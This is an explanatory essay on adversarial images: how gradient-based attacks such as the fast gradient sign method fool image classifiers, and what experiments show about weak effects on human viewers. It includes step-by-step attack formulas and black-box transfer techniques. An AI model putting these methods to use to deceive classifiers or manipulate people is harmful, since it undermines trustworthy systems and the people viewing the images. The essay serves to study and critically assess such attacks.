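# Adversarial images and the human mind: can a picture implant a thought?

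## What the claim says and how to test it

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered by computation to make an image-recognition system misidentify it. The alteration usually makes small changes to the brightness and colour of many pixels. To a person, the result looks like the original photograph, perhaps with some grain, but a program that labelled the original correctly may give the altered version an unrelated label with near certainty. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples", and in 2013 they and Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found an effective way to make them.

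These programs are mostly neural networks, which learn to label pictures from large collections of labelled photographs. For some years the usual view was that only machines made these errors, though nobody had checked thoroughly. Then, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people altered photographs for a fraction of a second and found that the alterations pushed their answers in the intended direction. Some fiction and nonfiction writers have imagined a far stronger effect, in which an image plants a chosen thought in a large share of its viewers.

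### Three claims that sound alike

"An image can put a thought in your head" may mean three different things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The claim that a picture can implant a thought may mean that an image brings an idea to mind. For example, a picture of an elephant makes people think of elephants. In this sense the claim is trivially true, and making such an image doesn't require an algorithm.

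The claim may mean that an image changes a perceptual judgement. The viewer looks at a spider and reports a snake, or picks one of two nearly identical photographs as the more cat-like. The experimenter records a category report (what a participant says the image shows), and people can give such a report without believing it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, asked participants questions such as which of two omelette pictures looked more like a cat. Participants could answer without believing that either picture showed a cat. Perception and belief can also differ in ordinary illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and no longer believes they are.

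The claim may instead mean thought implantation, in which an image gives its viewers a specific, lasting belief that its maker chose, without openly depicting that belief or giving reasons for it. For example, a large share of people who see a photograph of a lake might come to believe that their bank is about to fail, although nothing in the picture has to do with banks.

The last condition excludes ordinary persuasion by pictures, however effective. Photographs, maps and posters produce lasting beliefs of their makers' choosing every day. A forged photograph of a flooded high street may convince people that the street flooded just as well as a real one does. But viewers of the forgery can see what the claim is, and can doubt it or look for a second photograph. An implanted thought would arrive with no visible claim to doubt.

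People who speculate about the experiments tend to shift from one sense of the claim to another. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone might affect an election by altering a photograph of a politician so that he seems unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. An impression that he is untrustworthy is different from a belief that he took a bribe, and changing a vote is a further step. Veerabadran and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, were more careful. Their results suggest that an attack might make the politician's photograph look more cat-like or dog-like, but they left open whether any attack can change a quality like how trustworthy he looks.

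### Five measures

Nudging someone's answer in a laboratory falls far short of planting a belief in a population. Five measures help place a given result between the two.

- Share of viewers affected. Averages hide this. In one experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, participants gave the answer that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. Everyone leaning very slightly would produce that figure. So would 4% of people following the alteration every time while the other 96% guessed. The same researchers remark that an effect can be weak in any individual and still reliable across a population, but "reliable" there means that the average shift is repeatable, and a repeatable shift can leave nearly everybody's answers where they were.
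- Specificity. An image may produce the answer its maker chose, or it may only produce some change. Forced choice, where the participant must pick one of the offered answers, blurs the two. Somebody who sees a murky dog and has only the buttons "dog" and "cat" will press "cat" more often, whether or not anything in the picture looks like a cat. A belief sets a much harder standard: "cat" is one of two options, while "my bank will fail on Friday" is one sentence among a practically endless number.
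- Duration. Participants in the 2018 study had to answer within about three seconds of seeing the picture. A belief has to be there the next day.
- Viewing conditions. Those participants sat in a dim room on a fixed chair 61 cm from the screen and saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed at once by a burst of high-contrast random patterns. Someone looking at a phone can look for as long as they like, from any distance, and zoom in.
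- Survival of careful inspection or a warning. The photographs in the 2018 study generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. For a belief the warning is the stiffer test, since an idea that the viewer drops on hearing where it came from is a poor sort of implant.

An effect can be large on one measure and small on another. It might influence only a tiny share of viewers and still matter if a billion people saw the image, or it might influence a large share and vanish within a second.

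### How an adversarial image is made

A classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. Given a photograph of a dog, the classifier might return 0.92 for dog and 0.03 for cat, with the remaining 0.05 split among the other classes. Slightly raising the red value of one pixel shifts these probabilities by a tiny amount.

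Because every arithmetic step in the classifier is known, backpropagation, which engineers also use to train the network, can calculate in one pass how much the probability of "cat" would rise or fall with each of the 196,608 values. That list of slopes is the gradient with respect to the pixels. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a plain-language introduction, describes the rest as finding the direction that makes "cat" more probable and giving the picture of an airplane a little push that way.

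In full, a targeted attack, meaning one that aims at a particular wrong answer, goes like this:

1. The attacker takes an image $X$ and picks a target class $t$, the category that the model should report.
2. The attacker computes the loss $J = -\log P(t \mid X)$, which is large when the model thinks $t$ improbable and falls to zero as the probability of $t$ approaches 1.
3. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
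4. Each value moves by a small fixed step $\alpha$, up or down, whichever lowers the loss.
5. Any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original goes back to that limit, an operation known as clipping.
6. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 from the new image.

The problem that this procedure tries to solve is

$$\min_{X_{adv}} \; -\log P(t \mid X_{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X_{adv} - X \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

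and a single round of it is

$$X^{n} = \mathrm{clip}\big(X^{n-1} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X^{n-1}, t)),\; [X-\epsilon,\, X+\epsilon]\big)$$

with $X^0 = X$. The difference $X_{adv} - X$ is the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, adds the requirement that every pixel stay within the valid range, so that the result is still a displayable picture. Elsayed and colleagues used steps of 2 and a limit of 32 for most of their images, so a pixel value needed at least sixteen steps in the same direction to reach the limit.

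An untargeted attack drops the target. It raises the loss of the correct class and accepts whatever wrong answer comes out.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the most famous adversarial image in a single step, using a method described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that a network called GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, or about one level out of 255. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so it had not detected a faint picture of a gibbon hidden in the pattern. The paper's formula is untargeted, although OpenAI describes the pattern as calculated to produce "gibbon". The formula is $x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,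 x, y))$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ for the correct label. It pushes the image away from "panda" without specifying which label should replace it. An image that planted a chosen thought would need a targeted formula.

This one-step recipe is the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's inventors designed it for speed and that it does not find the smallest change that would work. Repeated small steps are better at finding small changes.

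Goodfellow and colleagues use a very simple classifier to explain why a change of one level in 255 can matter. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Write the weights as $w$, the image as $x$ and the perturbation as $\eta$. The perturbation changes the score from $w \cdot x$ to $w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$. If the attacker sets each element of $\eta$ to $+\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, every term of $w \cdot \eta$ changes the score in the same direction. The total shift is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values, so larger pictures allow a larger shift even though the limit $\epsilon$ stays the same. Random noise of the same strength hardly shifts the score, because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average.

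Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily, and the pattern that causes the errors doesn't look to them as if it has anything to do with 3s and 7s. Deep networks are more complicated, and the argument applies to them only to the extent that they behave roughly linearly, which Goodfellow and colleagues argue they largely do. Whether it also applies to people is a separate question, and there is at least some reason for doubt, because people can't make sense of the pattern.

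### The size of the change

The limit on the perturbation is called its budget, and researchers state it in one of two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\eta_i|$. The L2 norm is the overall size of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \eta_i^2}$. If every value in the 256-by-256 photograph moves by 2, the L∞ norm is 2 and the L2 norm is about 887. If only one value moves, by 200, both norms are 200. So a small L∞ budget allows a faint change everywhere but not a bright dot, while an L2 budget may do the reverse. The choice of norm also affects the steps of the attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant that divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs, so influential pixels move further than unimportant ones.

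The units of $\epsilon$ also vary. An $\epsilon$ of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale equals 8/255, or about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change to the panda image was roughly 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. Veerabadran and colleagues used 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the experiments with unlimited viewing time, and 32 in the one with brief exposures. Elsayed and colleagues used 32 and, in one condition, 40, knowing that viewers could notice changes of this size.

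Neither norm measures visibility. Changes within the same budget can be invisible in fur but show up as texture in a clear sky, and small changes stand out more in dark regions. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they notice. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that does this. Each participant sees ten bird photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others altered by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels, and judges whether each image has been tampered with.

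### Known models and transfer

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires knowing the model's internals. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the system "white-box", one with minimal or no knowledge "black-box", and cases in between "gray-box". A black-box attacker has two main options. The first is to send the model many slightly different images and estimate the gradient from its outputs, which NIST says now typically takes fewer than a thousand queries. The second, called transfer, is to train a substitute model, use its internals to make adversarial images, and try those images on the target.

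Nobody can measure the brain's gradients, such as how much making a pixel slightly redder would raise the chance that a particular person says "cat". An attacker could in principle query a person instead, but people are slow, get tired, and don't always give the same answer to the same picture. The most trials any participant completed in the 2018 study was 950, roughly the number of queries an attack on a machine might use for one image. Attacks on people have therefore relied on transfer, with a neural network as the substitute and the human viewer as the target.

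Transfer depends on how alike the two systems are. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, which responds confidently only near particular points it has learned. When both the deep network and the simpler model erred, the linear classifier picked the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. Attackers can improve transfer by designing one perturbation against several models at once because, as Elsayed and colleagues explain, an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool an arbitrary sixth. They designed their own images against ten networks, each with an added layer that imitates the blur of the human retina away from the centre of gaze.

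Reliance on transfer makes a negative result hard to interpret. If an image fools networks but doesn't affect people who have time to look at it, people may be robust. Or, as Elsayed and colleagues note, people may be quite vulnerable to some other image that current networks can't help find because they are too unlike the brain. By the same reasoning, a positive result gives only a lower bound on what is possible.

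### What counts as an adversarial example for a person

An adversarial example is usually defined as an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. Elsayed and colleagues take this definition from OpenAI and clarify two points that are commonly misread in ways that would rule out human victims by definition.

An adversarial example is defined by a mistake, not by a disagreement between a machine and people. If human judgement set the standard, humans could never fall short of it. Some tasks have a correct answer that doesn't depend on human opinion. For example, a person in a hurry may misjudge whether a number is prime. The right label for an altered photograph is less obvious, because the photograph no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues assume that the right label is the one people gave to the clean image, and that their small perturbations don't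 change it. This works when the viewers being tested are in a hurry, because an unhurried viewer can check the answer. Elsayed and colleagues concede that experiments meant to fool unhurried viewers would need a better source of truth than people looking at pictures.

It is also a misreading to require that the change be imperceptible. NIST writes that adversarial examples often escape human notice, which is a fair description of attacks on machines. But imperceptibility can't be part of the definition for people, because an image that changes what someone takes it to show has changed what they perceive. A visible perturbation can still be adversarial, and an image that implanted a belief could look very odd as long as it didn't show the belief's content. Adversarial examples have to cause a mistake, but thought implantation doesn't. A belief that happens to be true would still be planted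 if the viewer had come to hold it without any reason.

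## Machine perturbations shown to human viewers

The simplest way to test whether a perturbation designed on networks also affects people is to show it to them and record their answers. Elsayed and colleagues did this with pictures shown only briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues reported that work again as their Experiment 1 and added four experiments with fainter perturbations and no time limit. Both teams found that people's answers shifted slightly in the intended direction. The size of the shift needs careful interpretation, because an average over hundreds of people can be very precise without revealing much about any one of them.

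### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

The 38 participants in the 2018 study came from the researchers' institute, but none worked on the team's projects. Each session used one pair of categories: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds before the burst of random patterns, and the participant pressed one of two buttons to choose its category.

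The researchers rushed the viewers because people with time to look almost never mistake a dog for a cat, so a slight push toward "cat" would not show up in their answers. Rushed viewers make some mistakes even on unaltered photographs, and the researchers could check whether the perturbation added more.

The test favoured the attack because the perturbations people saw transferred very well between machines. The researchers designed the images using ten networks, each with a simulated retina, and for the main comparison kept only those that fooled all ten. Two other networks, not used in the design, gave the targeted wrong answer for between 57% and 89% of the altered images, depending on the category and condition.

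At an ε of 32 the changes were also large enough to notice, and any heavy grain makes a picture harder to recognise. To test whether the particular pattern mattered, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture, but its light and dark patches no longer line up with the dog's ears and muzzle. The two test networks gave the targeted answer for at most 1.5% of the flipped images. If grain alone caused people's errors, they would err equally often with the upright and the flipped pattern.

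They erred more often with the upright one. Veerabadran and colleagues estimated the difference in error rates at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

Elsayed and colleagues also counted how many people did worse, which helps show how many viewers an image affects. Most participants were tested on more than one category pair, giving 91 combinations of person and pair. In 61 of these, the person was less accurate with the upright pattern than with the flipped one (22 of 35 for pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, 23 of 32 for vegetables). Chance would give about 45. In the remaining third, the pattern had no effect or the opposite effect, even though the perturbations were strong and the viewers were hurried.

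### When both answers are wrong

In a forced choice, simply degrading a picture can also cause more mistakes, so an increase in mistakes doesn't prove that the perturbation pushed people toward a particular answer. The flipped pattern is only a partial control for this, because the upright pattern may happen to cover the parts of the dog that people need to recognize it.

Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which neither button was correct. For example, they might perturb a photograph of an airplane toward "dog" or "cat" with an ε of 40 and show it during a session on dogs and cats. The airplane has no dog or cat features to hide, so if the perturbation only degraded the picture, viewers should choose the targeted answer half the time. They chose it significantly more often than that in all three category pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for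 vegetables.

Participants also answered fastest in the category pairs where the effect was strongest, which the researchers took as a sign of greater confidence. This is weak evidence because the comparison rests on three averages. But when the correct answer was available, people tended to answer more slowly with the altered pictures, perhaps because the dog and the hint of cat were competing.

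A NeurIPS reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper suspected that participants made errors simply because dogs and cats look alike in a brief glimpse. But resemblance would produce as many errors with the flipped pattern as with the upright one, and it can't explain why people answer "dog" more often for an airplane perturbed toward "dog" than for one perturbed toward "cat". The trials with two wrong answers show that the direction of the perturbation matters, but not that anyone saw a dog in the airplane, because participants had no button for "airplane" or "neither".

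### What happens when people can look for longer

The same reviewer complained that people generally see the world without a time limit. This objection is better, and the researchers largely conceded it. In slides for a talk that September, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) concluded that the transfer to humans "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. Their example is a photograph of a spider perturbed toward "snake". Four of the six people who glimpsed it called it a snake, but none of the 13 survey respondents who had time to look did.

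That is only one picture, and the researchers picked it because it worked well when shown briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues ran a proper test, in which about 50 online participants sorted the dogs and cats with no time limit. Participants got 13.5% wrong with the upright perturbation and 8.9% wrong with the flipped one. Having more time to look therefore removes most of the mistakes, but perhaps not all of the effect. The researchers acknowledge that the remaining difference may arise because the perturbation covers informative parts of the animal, which would simply make it harder to recognize.

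The attack also works better on a borderline picture. Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that already looked rather like a dog, and a perturbation of only 8 levels made it look more like one, even to someone who looks at length. They didn't use this picture in the experiment.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports, contrary to the general finding, that images made with common attacks do fool people. The disagreement is partly about how to label an altered picture. If the attack has in effect redrawn it, a viewer who describes what it now looks like hasn't been fooled.

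### Pairs of nearly identical pictures

In Experiments 2 to 4, Veerabadran and colleagues looked for a way to detect a faint influence without rushing participants. When people judge a single photograph, its obvious content determines their answer. The researchers therefore showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, so that the obvious content couldn't favor either one, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The pair stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key.

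Participants did the task online, on their own computers. Each saw 104 pairs of images. Eight were attention checks with an obvious answer, such as whether a picture of a dog or one of a cat was more cat-like. Failing one check (two in Experiment 4) ended the session, and the researchers discarded that person's data. The researchers designed the perturbations to fool six networks and to keep working after random rotations, shifts and changes of size, so that the effect would survive differences in screens and seating. The simulated retina made little difference here.

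| Experiment | The two pictures in a pair | Participants | Average bias above the 50% chance level (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat, perturbed to be more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat perturbed to be less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Something that isn't a cat, perturbed toward "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
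| 4 | Something that is neither a cat nor a truck, perturbed toward "cat" in one version and toward "truck" in the other | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The cat is one example of the categories used. Experiments 2 and 3 also used dogs, birds and bottles, and Experiment 4 used four pairs: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. The biases in the table are averages over perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Every category or pair showed a bias above chance when the researchers analysed it separately. The bias grew with ε, and in Experiments 3 and 4 it grew faster for some categories than for others.

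Even the faintest perturbation, a change of at most 2 levels out of 255, shifted the average reliably in all three experiments. Most people probably can't see a change that small. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested a different kind of noise by showing 26 volunteers an original face photograph beside an altered copy and asking them to pick the altered one or say the two were the same. With changes of up to 4 levels, they were right 35% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three answers.

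Elsayed and Mozer, two of the researchers, report in their summary *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024) that participants typically said their choices felt arbitrary. They point out that people often use perceptual signals too weak for them to be aware of, and suggest that someone may see a vase of flowers while some activity in the brain registers a hint of cat.

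### Could people have been responding to something else?

Each of the three designs has a weakness. In Experiment 2, the question is natural because both pictures show a cat. But a perturbation might make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening it, and the opposite perturbation might blur it, so people might be choosing the clearer photograph.

Experiment 3 compares a perturbation with its mirror image, so both pictures are changed by the same amount. In a separate check, however, people judged the targeted pictures to be more distorted than the mirrored ones. Participants choosing the more cat-like omelette could therefore have picked the one that looked more distorted, without detecting anything to do with cats. The researchers tested for this and report that perceived distortion didn't account for the choices.

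The design of Experiment 4 rules out this kind of explanation more directly. The same two omelette pictures appear under two questions, "which is more cat-like?" and "which is more truck-like?". Someone who always prefers the sharper or stranger picture will pick the same one both times, be right once and wrong once, and score 50%. Only someone whose choice changes with the question can score higher. The drawback is that the questions are close to nonsense, and people may interpret them in different ways.

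Together, the three experiments make a convincing case that the average effect is real and is related to the target class, and further checks support this. The scores of individual pictures followed a roughly normal distribution in almost every condition, so the bias didn't come from a handful of unusual pictures. More conspicuous perturbations, such as texture painted into a clear sky, didn't produce detectably larger effects. When the researchers shuffled the data, the effects disappeared.

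People and machines agree much less closely about which pictures work best. For each picture, the researchers compared the human bias with the bias of a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. Squared, these mean that one ranking accounts for about 2% to 8% of the variation in the other. An attacker who used that network to choose the picture most likely to sway people would do only slightly better than by choosing at random.

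None of this changed what people thought the photographs were. When participants had to classify a single altered image, they made relatively few mistakes even at an ε of 16. That fits with Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), who found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that small perturbations from standard models leave people's category reports highly stable. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) presents the two studies as conflicting, but they used different measures. A person can call both pictures omelettes every time and still lean very slightly toward one of them when someone insists on knowing which is more like a cat. (Robust models are another matter, and small perturbations designed with them can change the category that people report.)

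### Images made with self-attention models

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked whether the kind of network used to design the perturbation matters. Convolutional networks, the usual choice in this research, slide small filters across the picture, so their early steps combine only neighbouring pixels. Self-attention networks cut the picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. The researchers trained both kinds on the same photographs, and both reached about 86% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

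In a repeat of Experiment 4, people chose the targeted picture 51.5% of the time when the perturbation came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when it came from self-attention networks. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them wasn't statistically significant.

Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of network directly. Its 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed by each kind of network, both toward the same class (cat, dog, bird or bottle) and with an ε of 16. They preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 points, a larger effect than in any of Experiments 2 to 4.

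Perturbations from self-attention networks have more visible structure. They tend to follow the edges of objects in the photograph, and an automatic edge detector found more edges in them. People's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edges between the two versions, so they may have been responding partly to the extra contour. Participants also had to pick one of the two versions and could choose one just because it looked slightly less unlike a cat, so the result doesn't mean that 60% of people saw a cat.

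### What 52% means

In Experiment 4, people gave the favoured answer on 52% of trials at an ε of 2. Veerabadran and colleagues gave the same kind of choice to a network they hadn't used to design the images, and it chose the favoured answer on 85.3% of trials.

Because guessing already gives 50%, these percentages make the perturbation look more powerful than it is. A simple model corrects for this. Suppose that the perturbation decides a fraction $p$ of the choices and that the rest are coin flips. The favoured answer then comes up in all of the decided choices and in half of the others:

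$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{p}{2}$$

Setting this equal to 0.52 gives $p = 0.04$, so under this model the perturbation determined 4% of human choices. For the network, setting it equal to 0.853 gives $p \approx 0.71$.

The 4% is a net figure. If the perturbation pushed 10% of choices toward the target and 6% away from it, the result would still be 52%. Veerabadran and colleagues note that inattention also lowers the figure, because participants who aren't looking can only guess. But inattention can't explain much of the gap between people and the network. Even if participants who had passed the attention checks ignored the pictures on a fifth of the trials, which would be a lot, the figure for the other trials would be only 5%.

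The model's 4% is a share of choices, not necessarily of people. The published statistics can roughly show whether a few people followed the perturbation every time or everyone leaned slightly toward it. Each participant made 96 choices, excluding attention checks. If the four perturbation sizes were equally common, 24 of those choices were at an ε of 2. If everyone had guessed on those 24, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/24}$, or about 10 points. The researchers report an effect size (the average bias divided by the standard deviation of people's scores) of 0.18. Since the average bias was 2 points, the actual standard deviation must have been about 11 points.

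Chance alone would produce nearly all of the variation between participants. If 4% of people had followed the perturbation every time, the standard deviation would have been around 14 points. The observed variation is some evidence that many people lean slightly towards the perturbation, rather than that a small group is highly susceptible, although the 52% is rounded and the comparison is only approximate.

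With an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 11 points, roughly 57% of participants would score above half. About 50% would have done so by luck with no perturbation at all, so the 57% is not the share of people the image influenced. An experimenter also couldn't identify the people it did influence without far more data. Telling a true 52% from pure guessing in a single person would take about 4,900 choices from that person, given the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

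A tiny average effect can still be statistically reliable if enough people take part, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. With 389 participants and a standard deviation of 11 points, the uncertainty is about 0.6 points, so a bias of 2 points is clearly different from zero. With 10,000 participants, the evidence would be about five times as strong by the same measure, but the perturbation would still determine one choice in 25.

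### Can a weak effect matter in a large population?

Veerabadran and colleagues argue that an effect this weak could matter across a population, because an attacker could use software to automatically generate perturbations aimed at a chosen outcome and apply them on a very large scale.

The arithmetic is correct. If a million people chose between two otherwise equal options, and a perturbation shifted the choice as it did in Experiment 4, about 520,000 would choose the favoured option instead of 500,000. Nobody could identify the extra 20,000 people, and they wouldn't know that they had been influenced. The experimental conditions also support the argument. Participants used their own screens and looked for as long as they liked, and at an ε of 2 they probably couldn't see that anyone had altered the pictures.

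However, this result depends mostly on the assumption that the two options are otherwise equal. Veerabadran and colleagues had to build pairs of nearly identical pictures because, in ordinary viewing, the obvious content of an image is so strong that the perturbation doesn't affect people's answers. Outside the laboratory, people usually have other reasons for their choices. Suppose a million shoppers are choosing between two brands of soup, and 5% of them are as undecided as somebody facing two identical omelettes. If the perturbation affects only those 50,000, it gains one brand about 1,000 sales, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point. That might be worth something to a soup company, but the calculation also assumes that an effect on which picture people judge more cat-like carries over to which product they buy, and none of the experiments tested that.

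The participants had also just read a question that told them what to look for. In Experiment 4 the same pair of pictures produced different choices depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. A shopper scrolling past a picture has no such question in mind. The hint of cat might still influence a later choice, and the researchers compare their effect to priming, in which something a person has encountered influences what they do afterwards. But their experiments didn't test for a later effect, because the pictures were still on the screen when the participants chose, and each trial ended with the choice.

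Neither study included a follow-up an hour or a day later. The researchers didn't test whether participants remembered the pictures differently or were more likely to think of cats afterward. They also didn't ask whether anyone believed the omelette had anything to do with a cat, and they had no reason to, since people mostly felt they were guessing even as they chose. If the effect ends with each trial, it can't build up. Someone who saw a thousand such pairs would make about 40 choices because of the perturbations, but the thousandth pair would have no more influence than the first.

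Showing the pictures to more people has the same limitation. It increases the number of slightly altered choices but doesn't make any of them last. Under the 4% model, the perturbation determines about 40,000 of a million viewers' choices, half of which would have been the same by chance. Each viewer is only choosing which picture looks more like a cat, and if everyone took the test again, the perturbation might determine the choices of a different 40,000 people.

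## Why the same images move machines more than people

With the faintest perturbation that Veerabadran and colleagues tested on pairs of pictures, people gave the answer it favoured on 52% of trials and a network did so on 85.3%. People may respond to the same features as networks but more weakly, in which case a stronger version of the same perturbation might influence them more. Or they may respond mostly to other features, in which case an image could become far more effective on the network without affecting people any more.

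Faint perturbations do little to distinguish between these possibilities because people barely respond to them. Researchers have learned more from images with bold patterns that networks label confidently.

### Guessing the machine's label

Some of these images look like nonsense. An evolutionary algorithm makes them by repeatedly changing a picture at random and keeping the changes that raise a network's confidence in some label. One result is a round golden blob that the network AlexNet labels "bagel". Others look like coloured television static, and their makers described them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

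Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people really can't make sense of such pictures. They told online participants about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. In one of the eight experiments, they asked only "What is this?" Seven experiments had 200 participants each, and the last had 400. The table compares their results with the average agreement that Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, later calculated from the same data.

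| Task | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement with the machine | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense pattern: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Nonsense pattern: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Nonsense pattern: guess the machine's label among 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Nonsense pattern: "What is this?", same 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
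| Match a label to one of eight static-like pictures | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: what did the machine misread it as? | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a patch of noise in one corner | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D object with a misleading surface texture | 83% | 60% | 50% |

A person might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are that colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran the experiment in the second row, where the alternative to "bagel" was "pretzel", AlexNet's second-ranked label. Most people still tended to choose the top-ranked label.

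In the third row, 88% of participants beat chance, but the average participant matched the machine on only about 5 of 48 pictures. Zhou and Firestone counted participants as beating chance if they matched it on at least 2 pictures, and also counted half of those who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half of the pictures.

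Zhou and Firestone's count is a reasonable way to test whether nearly everybody picks up something from the pictures, and it seems that they do, but it doesn't measure how much. Agreement with the machine's labels also varied widely across pictures. People did well on some patterns that depict their target, such as one that looks like a chain-link fence, but on 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the 48 labels by how many people chose them for each picture, the machine's label came ninth or tenth on average.

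### What happens when the options change

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using crude features such as colour and curvature to rule out unsuitable labels. In their first experiment, they offered four labels for each of ten of the patterns. One pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". For this pattern, half of the 200 participants chose among labels that fit an orange curve about equally well (volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp), while the others chose from "volcano" and three random labels.

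People picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were lookalikes. Guessing would give 25%. If the correction for guessing used for the pairs of pictures also applies here, the machine's label determined about 33% of choices with random alternatives and 5% with lookalikes. The network chose "volcano" with over 99% confidence from a thousand labels that included all the lookalikes.

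The researchers picked the lookalikes by eye, and a hard enough search for tempting wrong answers can lower agreement, so neither 5% nor 33% is people's true rate of agreement with machines. But the drop shows that the orange curve suggests a family of objects to people rather than a specific one.

The choice of image matters as much. The evolutionary algorithm had produced five images for each category. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most like the category, such as a penguin, and which looked least like it. They then showed the best and worst images to new participants, with random alternatives. Agreement with the networks was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the networks classified both sets with the same confidence.

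Images made in other ways influenced people even less. The researchers made their own static-like images by following a network's gradients, but people matched them to labels at chance, and no image did reliably better. The same happened with static-like images that other researchers had designed to fool a network trained on handwritten digits.

Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people will tend to judge an attack's images to resemble the target if the attack has visible noise, transfers well and fools a system with human-level accuracy. For their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks confidently gave the same label. People picked that label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, and slightly less often than chance when they were lookalikes. These results fit the conjecture if "resemble" means that an image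 looks more like a volcano than like a random object, but not if it must also look more like a volcano than like a lookalike such as a table lamp.

### Looking like a bagel and looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone distinguish guessing a machine's label for an image from seeing the object it names. They doubt that their participants recognised most of the images in the ordinary sense, quickly and without prompting, or could easily have named the targets without some idea of the options. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and people have separate concepts for the two. A classifier has only its list of labels and must return the best fit, as must a participant in a forced-choice task.

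Agreement between people and machines therefore shows only that they sometimes choose alike when both must choose. A participant can correctly guess "bagel" while being sure the picture shows a golden blob. Nor did the picture implant the idea of a bagel, because the experimenter had already supplied it by putting the word on the screen. The picture only led the participant to favour "bagel" over "pinwheel".

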